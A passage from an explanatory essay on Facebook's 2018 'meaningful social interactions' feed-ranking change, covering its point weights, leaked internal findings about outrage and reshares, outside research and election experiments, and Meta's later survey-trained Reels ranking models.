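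In April 2016, Facebook also began predicting how long someone would read an article after clicking on it, according to its post *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016). It ignored loading time and counted reading time only up to a threshold, to avoid accidentally favoring long articles.

Facebook also paid people to judge their feeds. Carrigan (2016), in *the rise of human centred data science at facebook*, quotes a Slate article about a panel that Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, set up in summer 2014. Several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, came to an office every day and gave detailed feedback on the posts they saw. MarTech's *Facebook’s Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide* reported that the company later extended the panel to other countries.

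By February 2016, more than a thousand people were rating their feeds every day, and Facebook was surveying tens of thousands more. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) gives the survey question as "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?", answered with one to five stars. Facebook began to rank posts by combining two predictions: how likely the user was to want the post near the top of the feed, and how likely they were to like, click, share or comment on it. In October 2017, Nieman Lab (2017) quoted Facebook's description of its ranking, which still included predictions of reading time, whether someone would finish a video, and whether they would call a story informative.

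These older signals all concern one person's experience of a post. MSI counts what people do in response to each other, so someone who enjoys a post without responding adds no points. Mosseri called the change a "rebalancing", which suggests the older signals stayed in the formula with less influence.

### A public motive and an internal one

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change on 11 January 2018. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) quotes him telling users that his product teams would shift their focus from helping them find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Mosseri told CNN that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform" and undervaluing their interactions.

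Zuckerberg cited research on well-being to justify the change. He said that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for us, while passively reading articles or watching videos "may not be as good", even when they are entertaining or informative (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing*).

Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had described the evidence a month earlier in *Hard Questions*. One experiment randomly assigned some University of Michigan students to read Facebook for ten minutes and others to post or talk to friends there. The readers were in a worse mood at the end of the day. In a study by Facebook and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in social support, depression and loneliness. The improvements were larger when they talked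 with close friends.

This research gives Facebook a reason to show more posts from friends and fewer videos from publishers, but much less reason to reward every kind of interaction. Ginsberg and Burke wrote that people had to interact one-on-one to get the benefits, and that broadcasting status updates wasn't enough. They also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. Unhappy people may spend more time scrolling and liking, so the study doesn't show that liking posts does harm, but it gives little reason to award a point for every like.

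Facebook also had a business reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report on the internal documents, found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Original posts, such as the photo and paragraph someone might post when their dog dies, had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped this. Employees feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

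Zuckerberg wrote that he expected the change to reduce "the time people spend on Facebook and some measures of engagement," and the company's shares fell by more than 5% before the market opened the next day. Inside the company, the goal was to raise other kinds of engagement, especially comments and original posts.

Both motives led Facebook to show less video and more posts from friends. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. The motives conflict when an interaction makes someone feel worse but keeps them commenting. For example, a man who spends his lunch break arguing with strangers about immigration helps reverse the fall in comments, but the research on close friends gives no reason to think the argument is good for him.

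A Facebook data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the decline and "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams did conclude that video and other professional content was probably part of the problem. If people were posting less for some other reason, such as not wanting their employers to see their holiday photos, reordering the feed would not remove that reason.

### How employees set the weights in little over a month

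Facebook decided in November 2017 to make meaningful interactions its goal, and wanted a first version of the metric by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's account of the documents for CNN, quotes a note of 21 December in which employees asked how, in a little over one month, they could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment.

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries, asking what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. The answers let Facebook compare close friends with acquaintances, and comments with shares. Whom people interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the person resharing and that person's friends.

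The employees also drew on experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many additional original posts people would write after getting more feedback of each kind.

Such an experiment can produce a weight. In an invented example, if 1,000 extra likes lead people to write 2 more posts, and 1,000 extra comments lead them to write 60 more, then a comment is worth 30 likes. Facebook set its actual weights by combining the experiments with the surveys and, as Metz describes it, with trial and error and human judgement.

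These experiments measure what gets people to post, not what satisfies them. If a woman's post about a local school draws three insulting comments and she writes two more posts to defend herself, the insults would count as a benefit. Ten kind comments on a photo of a new baby would show no benefit if the mother treasured them but didn't post again for a month. The method makes sense as a response to the decline in original posts, but it can't show whether an interaction was meaningful in the sense Zuckerberg had promised.

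It also leaves out most of the audience. The survey asked people about feedback they gave and received, and the experiments followed people whose posts received feedback. Neither covered people who only read the comments, although the points would help decide what those people saw.

A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that a "significant amount of internal and external research" went into the metric. She also said it was not a "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. At least one of the weights seems to predate the December research. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Facebook had treated emoji reactions as five times more valuable than likes since 2017, and the new scale used the same ratio.

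### The points

The December note gave these as the final weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The figures come from Metz's report. Hagey and Horwitz give the same points for likes, reactions and reshares, but they list an RSVP at 30 points and a "reply to an invite" separately at 5. They may have seen a different version of the scale. Metz's figure has the clearer origin because she ties it to a dated note.

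A comment counted as significant if it had "at least 5+ unique tokens" (a token is a piece of text, usually about one word). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. The scale gave a plain reshare as many points as a reaction, although many people in the survey had said they cared little about being reshared.

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the relationship between the two people. For members of the same group the multiplier was 0.5, and for strangers it was 0.3. The total for a post is therefore

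MSI = Σ (points for the interaction × multiplier for the relationship)

Here is how two invented posts would score. Neither CNN nor the Journal gives a multiplier for friends, so the example assumes 1.

| | Family photo, friends responding | Political post, strangers arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 30 × 1 = 30 | 0 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Long comments | 2 × 30 = 60 | 60 × 30 = 1,800 |
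| Points before the multiplier | 90 | 1,900 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | 90 | 570 |

The argument scores more than six times as much as the photo, even after losing 70% of its points because the people are strangers. The photo would need 16 more long comments from friends to catch up. A post's points also had no upper limit, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents.

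These totals exist only after people have responded. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that, to rank posts, Facebook would predict which ones users might want to interact with their friends about, and show those higher. With the published points, a 1% chance of a long comment on a friend's post counts as much as a 30% chance of a like. The family photo could still rank first for an aunt who comments on everything her niece posts. For a cousin who would only "like" the photo, the political post would rank higher if it had even a modest chance of drawing him into the argument.

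### Who interacts, and what they write

The survey had found that who interacts matters more than how, but the published points seem to put more weight on how. A long comment earns 30 times as many points as a like, while a friend's interaction earns about 3.3 times as many as the same interaction from a stranger, if friends count as 1. A stranger's long comment is therefore worth 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends. Even a stranger's angry reaction, at 1.5 points, is worth more than a friend's like.

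Facebook may have used a higher multiplier for close friends, which would narrow this difference. But if the multiplier for friends was 1, the multiplier for strangers would have to be about 0.03 for the relationship to matter as much as the type of interaction. The political argument would then score 63, less than the family photo. Facebook didn't have to choose a number that low, since a conversation with a stranger can be worth having. Still, it is hard to see how 0.3 follows from people's survey answers.

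The research also had a gap that no choice of multiplier could fix. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to CNN that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts, or about the comments they might leave on other people's posts. Facebook used length as a proxy for effort, but people can also put effort into unpleasant comments. "So sorry for your loss" and "You are a complete idiot" each have five different words and earn 30 points, while "Congratulations!" from a sister is too short to meet the definition.

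Facebook had a separate rule against "engagement bait", its term for goading people into commenting. Mosseri wrote that such bait did not produce meaningful interactions and that Facebook would continue to demote posts that used it. The rule might catch a page that asks followers to type "yes" if they love their mothers. A post that provokes a furious argument without asking anyone to comment would be harder to catch, and it fits quite well with Mosseri's description of the posts Facebook wanted, which "inspire back-and-forth discussion in the comments".

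Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, told CNN that people in Myanmar see Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network. A formula built around friends could work differently there, and a survey of five large countries might not reveal the difference.

Facebook's spokeswoman said the company ran three tests before launch, giving a subset of users versions of the scale at different strengths. Zuckerman thought a change this large needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". More tests of the same kind would not have shown how publishers would change their posts, because such tests compare how users respond to posts that already exist. A newspaper or political party has little reason to write differently while only a small share of its readers have the new ranking, but much more reason once it applies to everyone.

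## What Facebook's 2018 change did to the feed

Facebook gave points to comments, reshares and reactions because people were interacting less. In tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, according to the internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many users thought the quality of their feeds had gone down.

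Both findings come from the documents that Frances Haugen disclosed. The reporters who read the documents gave no figures for either finding, so outsiders can't tell how many more people came back each day or how many thought their feeds were worse.

### More comments, but worse feeds

Metz describes a more positive research note, dated 6 November 2019. The note described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, and listed increases in likes and comments between users, in daily users and in revenue. An increase relative to the old ranking can still be a decrease from the previous year. Suppose comments would have dropped by 10% in a year under the old ranking but dropped by only 4% under the new one. An A/B test would show about 7% more comments in the group with the new ranking, although both groups commented less than they did a year earlier.

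The accounts conflict more seriously on time. Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz reports that, according to the 2019 note, people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both may be right, because people can spend more time in the feed and less on Facebook as a whole. The accounts may also cover different periods, since one concerns tests in August and the other covers the whole year.

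The surveys are the most direct evidence of satisfaction in these documents, and their results moved in the opposite direction from daily use. They took place about half a year after the launch, when some of the usual annoyance at changes to a familiar product should have worn off. In another memo, employees reported that content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and that users found it more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz write that the extra credit for comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

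The business gains were uneven too. In April 2018, Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. According to the 2019 note, Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more videos. By the end of September, the company had chosen 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" that combined MSI with video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, or visits to Facebook, and that improving the ranking of public content would work better.

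Within about a year, employees had decided that the best way to get more visits was to work on the kind of content that the 2018 change had pushed down. This shows that MSI had stopped serving one of the business purposes behind it. It could still have been succeeding at its original task, since a feed can encourage conversation without encouraging more visits.

### How publishers and parties responded

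Facebook had warned publishers that they would lose traffic. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from Comscore, which measures online audiences. Between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart and 53% at Topix, which ran local community forums. These figures cover traffic from all sources, so Facebook may not have caused all of the declines, though Topix's former chief executive said that Facebook had been its main source of visitors.

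Publishers that wanted to recover their audience had to find out which posts still did well. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

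The published points make his complaint plausible. If only a quarter of those comments were long enough to count as significant, and all of that quarter were between strangers, they would earn 4,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 36,000 points. A post about a rescued dog would need 36,000 likes from friends to match that, assuming a multiplier of 1 for friends. Still, BuzzFeed had an obvious interest in opposing any ranking change that reduced its traffic, and one striking post doesn't show how the change affected other posts.

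In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a Facebook researcher reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher then examined 13 other popular publishers and websites and found that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. Clicks bring publishers visitors and advertising money, so the researcher warned that some would exploit negativity at their audience's expense, and that these incentives did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

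The link between comments and clicks has several possible explanations. Angry comments may have pushed a post into more feeds or made people curious about the article. A provocative headline could also attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other. Publishers can notice that provocative headlines attract clicks without knowing which explanation is right.

Political parties described similar effects to Facebook. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard comparable complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties claimed to have changed their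 policy positions to suit the platform.

The documents are good evidence that parties made these complaints and that Facebook employees took them seriously, but weaker evidence that the ranking caused the change in tone. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and a party that has become more negative may prefer to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43% in 15 months. Those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have produced many insults under any ranking.

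Even so, the parties' account plausibly describes how parties compete. If one party attacks its rivals and reaches twice as many voters, a rival that keeps posting about pensions loses ground. Both may end up posting attacks, although each would prefer that neither did. The Spanish parties reportedly felt trapped in this way.

### Credit for reshares further down the chain

Facebook's researchers blamed part of the problem on reshares. They wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster.

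Later, data scientists focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI. It ranked a post higher in a user's feed if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

A simplified formula with invented numbers shows the effect, since the leaked reports don't include the real one. Suppose Facebook is choosing what to show a woman named Ana.

| | Friend's holiday photo | Rumour about a vaccine |
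|---|---|---|
| Points expected from Ana's own response | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance that Ana reshares it | 0 | 5% |
| Points expected further down the chain if she does | 0 | 40 |
| Downstream points | 0 | 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Ana is more likely to respond to the photo, but the rumour ranks first because it gets downstream points for the argument it might start among people she has never met. Those points are the hardest part of the formula to defend as a guide to what Ana values.

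In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

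Zuckerberg's condition made the repair hard to approve. Downstream MSI was meant to increase comments and shares, so removing it would probably reduce them. If employees suspect that a metric counts the wrong things, a fall in that metric can't show that the repair is bad. Zuckerberg's position is defensible if people would have valued the lost interactions, but the MSI total doesn't distinguish those from quarrels. The only source for his condition is Stepanov's account of the meeting.

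Facebook later moved toward what its researchers had proposed, at least for politics. In August 2021, it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

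That policy lasted until January 2025, when Meta stopped pushing down news and civic content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to news posts fell during those years, while reactions to sports, entertainment and retail pages did not. The supply of news posts hadn't fallen, which suggests that ranking caused the decline. The decline stopped after the policy ended.

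### The angry reaction falls from five points to zero

Facebook's formula initially gave every emoji reaction five points. The Washington Post put "Five points for anger" in its headline, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that readers might think Facebook had singled out anger, when "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" earned the same. The objection is fair as far as Facebook's intentions go, but the formula still rewarded posts that made people angry.

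Reactions also mean different things in different places. In December 2019, when all reactions still had equal weight, an employee wrote that people in Myanmar took "haha" on a serious post as an insult. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 employees announced that it would fall to zero around 1 October. The same revision would stop counting some "bad interactions", such as deleted or single-character comments.

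Public relations had some part in the choice. In a planning document from July 2020, employees described consulting the communications department on whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable". Since both options were low, this doesn't explain why they wanted a low number.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence but were just as active, according to Nieman Lab's summary of The Washington Post's report. If those findings are right, Facebook could have made this change earlier without losing any activity, and signals of strong feeling don't always help to keep people active.

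The new weight did not change the larger reward for arguments, which came from comments. In the invented political post from the previous section, strangers' angry reactions supplied 30 of the 570 points, and their long comments supplied the other 540. Someone who wrote an angry five-word comment instead of pressing the angry button would have earned the post more points than before.

### Did the whole platform become angrier?

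"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a Facebook spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The company added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that research showed meaningful contact with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Backstrom said that people would exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

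The statement is true, but it addresses a much bigger accusation than the one in the memos. Facebook's researchers had written that the ranking rewarded outrage in politics and news on Facebook. That could be true even if the ranking had no effect on how Americans felt about each other. Outside researchers have studied both questions, but they had better data on what people posted and clicked than on what they felt.

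Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) reports that NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found engagement in the first few months of 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018. It was only about 10% higher than in 2017, so much of the increase was a recovery from a poor year. Articles about abortion, religion and guns did well, and "angry" was the top reaction to political content. The most-shared story of early 2019 was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. It probably spread because readers elsewhere thought the words "in our area" meant their own area.

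*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) covers more than a thousand local party organisations in the United States. Reuning and his co-authors gave the totals for shares of these parties' posts in an interview, *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (Kissell, 2022).

| Shares of local parties' posts | January to June 2018 | January to June 2019 |
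|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 |
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |

Shares of Democratic posts more than tripled, while shares of Republican posts rose elevenfold, even though the Democrats posted more often. The shift came in autumn 2018, and the researchers found no similar shift on Twitter.

Meta called it "implausible" that its ranking was responsible, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. It argued that MSI had reduced public content such as party posts, and that a divisive election season was a better explanation. Neither argument is decisive, because Facebook could have shown fewer party posts overall while favouring those that provoked the most comments, and an election might have been expected to affect Twitter too. The timing is a bigger problem for the researchers' explanation, because the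 break came more than half a year after Facebook announced the new ranking. Reuning himself said the researchers could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence on why points for comments might favour partisan material. It covers how Americans responded to links from 1,231 popular news sites between 2017 and 2020. Strongly liberal and strongly conservative users commented and pressed "angry" more often per view than people in the middle. Resharing was spread more evenly. A formula that awards 30 points for a long comment therefore gives the most weight to people with the strongest views, and the posts they comment on then reach other users.

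Engagement with news fell throughout 2017, rose from early 2018 and fell again from early 2020. Both shifts came close to known changes in Facebook's ranking. After the 2018 shift, the gap between the news sites that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened moderately for a time. The share of clicks going to low-quality sites dropped suddenly around March 2018 and then climbed back. In 2020, the gap widened much more even though engagement was falling, so division didn't simply rise with engagement. The pandemic began at about the same time, and Fraxanet and colleagues don't claim to have shown that ranking caused either shift.

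For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Zaman, Couto and Garimella collected posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They compared what happened after the 2018 change with a forecast of what would have happened without it. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast, enough to raise a share of 18% to about 21%, but the number of political posts hardly changed.

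Zaman and colleagues used data on what pages and groups published, not what Facebook displayed, so it can't show that Facebook filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, as they conclude. If the political share rose while the number of political posts stayed flat, pages must have published fewer posts about other things than predicted by a forecast based on the years before 2018. That fits Peretti's complaint that posts about animals and self-care no longer reached people, since publishers have little reason to keep making posts that don't reach people. The estimated rise in the political share was 22.1% by the fourth year, but the forecast could not have anticipated the pandemic and presidential election that had occurred by then.

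### The 2020 election experiments

Experiments can separate the effects of ranking from those of elections and pandemics. Academics working with Meta ran several on consenting American users between 24 September and 23 December 2020. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, 2023). In another, the chronological-feed test mentioned earlier, they showed people the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

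Most of the Facebook results below come from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). The changes in time spent are derived from figures there and in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

| Compared with the normal feed | No reshares | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on Facebook | about −5% | about −21% |
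| Political content | nearly −20% | +15.2% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | −30.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil posts | not given | −43% |
| Political polarisation | no significant change | no significant change |

The reshare experiment supports part of what Facebook's researchers had written, since reshares did carry a lot of material from untrustworthy sources. But they carried even more from trustworthy ones, and people whose feeds had them removed saw less than half as much political news and knew less about current events. Removing every reshare is much less targeted than removing the extra credit for predicted reactions further down the reshare chain.

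The results for the newest-first feed are harder to interpret. That feed contained more political and untrustworthy material than the ranked feed, so Facebook's ranking in late 2020 was, on balance, reducing how much of it people saw. But the newest-first feed also contained far fewer uncivil posts, as one would expect if ranking by predicted comments favours quarrels. As with time spent, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one part of the ranking.

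The ranked feed in the experiment was also not typical. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the published study did not report them. In a separate Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may have come from these temporary measures.

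A rough calculation suggests that the ranked feed would have kept some of its advantage without the emergency measures. It had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. If the measures cut such content in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole three months and didn't affect the other feed, the ranked feed would have had about 22% less without them. The two studies define untrustworthy content differently, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Bagchi and colleagues also note that the public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect.

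Critics have also questioned the project's independence. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the collaboration as its independent rapporteur, concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Meta could not veto the findings, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

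Changing Facebook's ranking for three months during a bitter election had no detectable effect on polarisation, which counts against the strongest claims about that ranking. A third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable change in eight attitudes either. But three months is short compared with years of using Facebook, and the participants' friends still read ranked feeds before choosing what to post.

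The experiments are also almost no help in judging the Polish party's claim. The party claimed to have changed its posts because the ranking had changed for all its voters at once, whereas the experiments showed the newest posts first to only a few thousand Americans, which would not lead any party to rewrite its campaign. Testing the claim would require different rankings in different countries. Facebook came close to this in 2018, when it gave 11 countries more video and less MSI. Comparing how parties' posts changed there and elsewhere would provide more direct evidence about the claim than any of the 2020 results, though it would not be a true experiment because Facebook didn't choose those countries at random.

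## Short-video feeds train on survey answers

A year after Facebook began giving posts points for the comments and reshares they were likely to draw, it started asking people whether posts were worth their time. A quarrel can earn a post thousands of points even if everyone involved later thinks it was a waste of time. In *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) announced in May that Facebook would use the answers to rank links. Facebook added photos and videos in August. They wrote that "the quality of time spent" on Facebook mattered, not the amount.

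### From worthwhile posts to recommended video

Facebook asked some users, "Is this post worth your time?" (Gupta, 2021, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*). It looked through the answers for signs that someone would find a post worthwhile. It then combined these signs with the type of post, who had shared it and how much engagement it had received to predict how people it hadn't asked would answer.

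Facebook's 2016 survey had asked how much people wanted to see a story in their feeds. Someone may want to read about an actor's divorce and decide five minutes later that it wasn't worth reading, so that question and the newer one can get different answers. Gupta argued that the new surveys gave a more complete picture than engagement because people mostly answered them when they weren't reacting to a post.

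Surveys also influenced the weights in the formula. In an example from Facebook (2021), a user named Juan was more likely to "like" a friend's running video than an article, but more likely to share the article. To settle such conflicts, Facebook considered which actions people described in surveys as more meaningful and worth their time. Surveys could therefore affect the feed both through the predicted survey answer about a post and through the weights on likes and shares.

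In July 2020, Facebook began using surveys, along with hides and reports, to predict which posts people would not want to see. The following spring, it tested asking people whether posts were inspirational and whether they wanted more or fewer posts about subjects such as cooking or politics. Gupta wrote that Facebook would also look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of. Angry reactions had earned posts no points since 2020, and they later began to count against them. In its list of the predictions behind the Facebook feed, Meta says it uses a predicted angry reaction to rank a post lower.

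Clegg, in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, announced the publication of that list in June 2023. It covers posts from friends, groups and pages, and sorts the main predictions into three categories by how well they identify valuable posts. The predictions Meta tends to use most include how long someone will watch a video. "Worth your time" is in the second category, with likes and comments.

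Viewing time matters even more when a video comes from a stranger. Facebook Watch, the site's video section, had more than 1.25 billion viewers a month, according to *PIE* (2023), a paper by Meta engineers. Facebook now also recommends short videos called Reels. The 2018 points work poorly for Reels because viewers usually don't know who made a clip and can swipe to the next one without commenting. But Facebook can measure viewing time for every clip, and the first of the ten predictions Meta lists for Reels is how long someone is likely to watch.

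*PIE* warns of a feedback loop, because a recommendation system learns mainly from people's responses to videos it has already recommended. If it has never shown a woman any woodworking, her viewing record can't reveal that she would enjoy it. The system described in the paper therefore tries unfamiliar subjects on purpose, which often makes a feed less relevant at first. A survey can't reveal that interest either, but it can help show whether she watched the videos she did see because they interested her.

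### A small model on top of a large one

In January 2026, Meta described how Facebook Reels uses a survey for this. Every day, Facebook asks people in a random share of viewing sessions one question about a clip they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Facebook collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for who gets the survey and who ignores it.

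A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a large ranking model from scratch, so Meta keeps its main model and trains a small layer on top, which it calls the User True Interest Survey model, or UTIS. The layer takes as inputs the main model's predictions and new features describing the user and the video. Meta converts the five-point answers to yes or no and trains the layer to estimate the probability of a yes.

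Suppose the main model predicts that a viewer will watch each of two clips for 30 seconds. It gives the first a 6% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a hide, and the second a 1% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a hide. If people tended to say that earlier clips with predictions like the second clip's didn't match their interests, the layer gives the second clip a low score despite its predicted watch time. The layer is small enough to learn such patterns from few answers, but it gives two clips the same score if all its inputs are the same for both.

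Meta adds the layer's score to the final ranking formula, where a high score gives a clip a modest boost and a low score pushes it down. It also uses the layer's predictions earlier, when gathering candidates, to reorder its profile of each person's interests and to train some of the models that find candidates. The layer lets Meta use a small number of real survey answers to estimate many more, but any errors in those estimates affect both which clips are gathered and how they are ranked.

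### What the Reels survey changed

Meta had previously used rules of thumb to infer people's interests from their behaviour. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches those rules picked, compared with 63.2% of the new model's matches (precision). The new model also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4% (recall), and 71.5% of all its guesses were right, up from 59.5% (accuracy).

Meta doesn't give the share of clips that viewers considered a match, but these figures imply it. A method can be wrong by picking a clip that isn't a match or by missing one that is. Adding up both kinds of error gives

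share of matches = (1 − accuracy) / (recall/precision + 1 − 2 × recall)

The answer is about 39% for both the old rules and the new model. For 1,000 clips in the survey, the figures are roughly as follows.

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Clips picked as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Picked, and the viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Picked, but the viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| True matches missed | 215 | 133 |

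Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. That method would never find anything to recommend, but the comparison shows how poorly Meta had been inferring interests from behaviour. The survey model is clearly better, though it still misses a third of the matches.

Meta then ran an A/B test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. These are the company's own figures, and its post doesn't include margins of error, the length of the test or a definition of total engagement.

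Meta trained the model on answers to this question, so better answers are the least we should expect from it. They show that people saw more clips matching their interests, but they don't show that interest match is the right thing to ask about. Meta also reported that every use of the model improved its top-level measure of retention. That would be more independent evidence, but Meta gave no figure.

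Meta's page about Reels, updated in June 2026, lists ten predictions, none of which comes from a survey. The page covers only "some of the significant predictions", so Facebook may well still use the survey score. The omission is consistent with Meta's description of the score as a modest adjustment to a formula made up mostly of predictions about viewing.

### Asking people whether they will come back

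In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared interest match with two other survey questions to see which best predicted whether people would return the next day. They ran the surveys in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, on the video feed of a large, unnamed social media platform.

| Measure | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the person is to come back to the platform for "more posts like this" | 63,708 |
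| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

The researchers first interviewed eight Americans to check that people understood the new question. They report that seven of the eight (87.5%) consistently told it apart from the other two. On the platform, the survey appeared right after a video, whether the person had watched it or skipped it. A survey shown only to people who kept watching would have missed many of the videos that put people off.

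Answers to the new question, about wanting to return, correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest match. For videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself, the correlation was stronger with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest match (0.55). Interest match had the stronger correlation for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.65, against 0.51).

To test the questions, Bakhshi and colleagues first built a model that predicted, without survey answers, whether each person would return the next day. A return meant watching more than a minimal amount of recommended video, so opening the app by accident didn't count. The model used 28 days of history, the same day's activity, what the person did with the video, the video's subject, and the person's age group and time on the platform. They then added the answer to one question at a time. They divided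 the data into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

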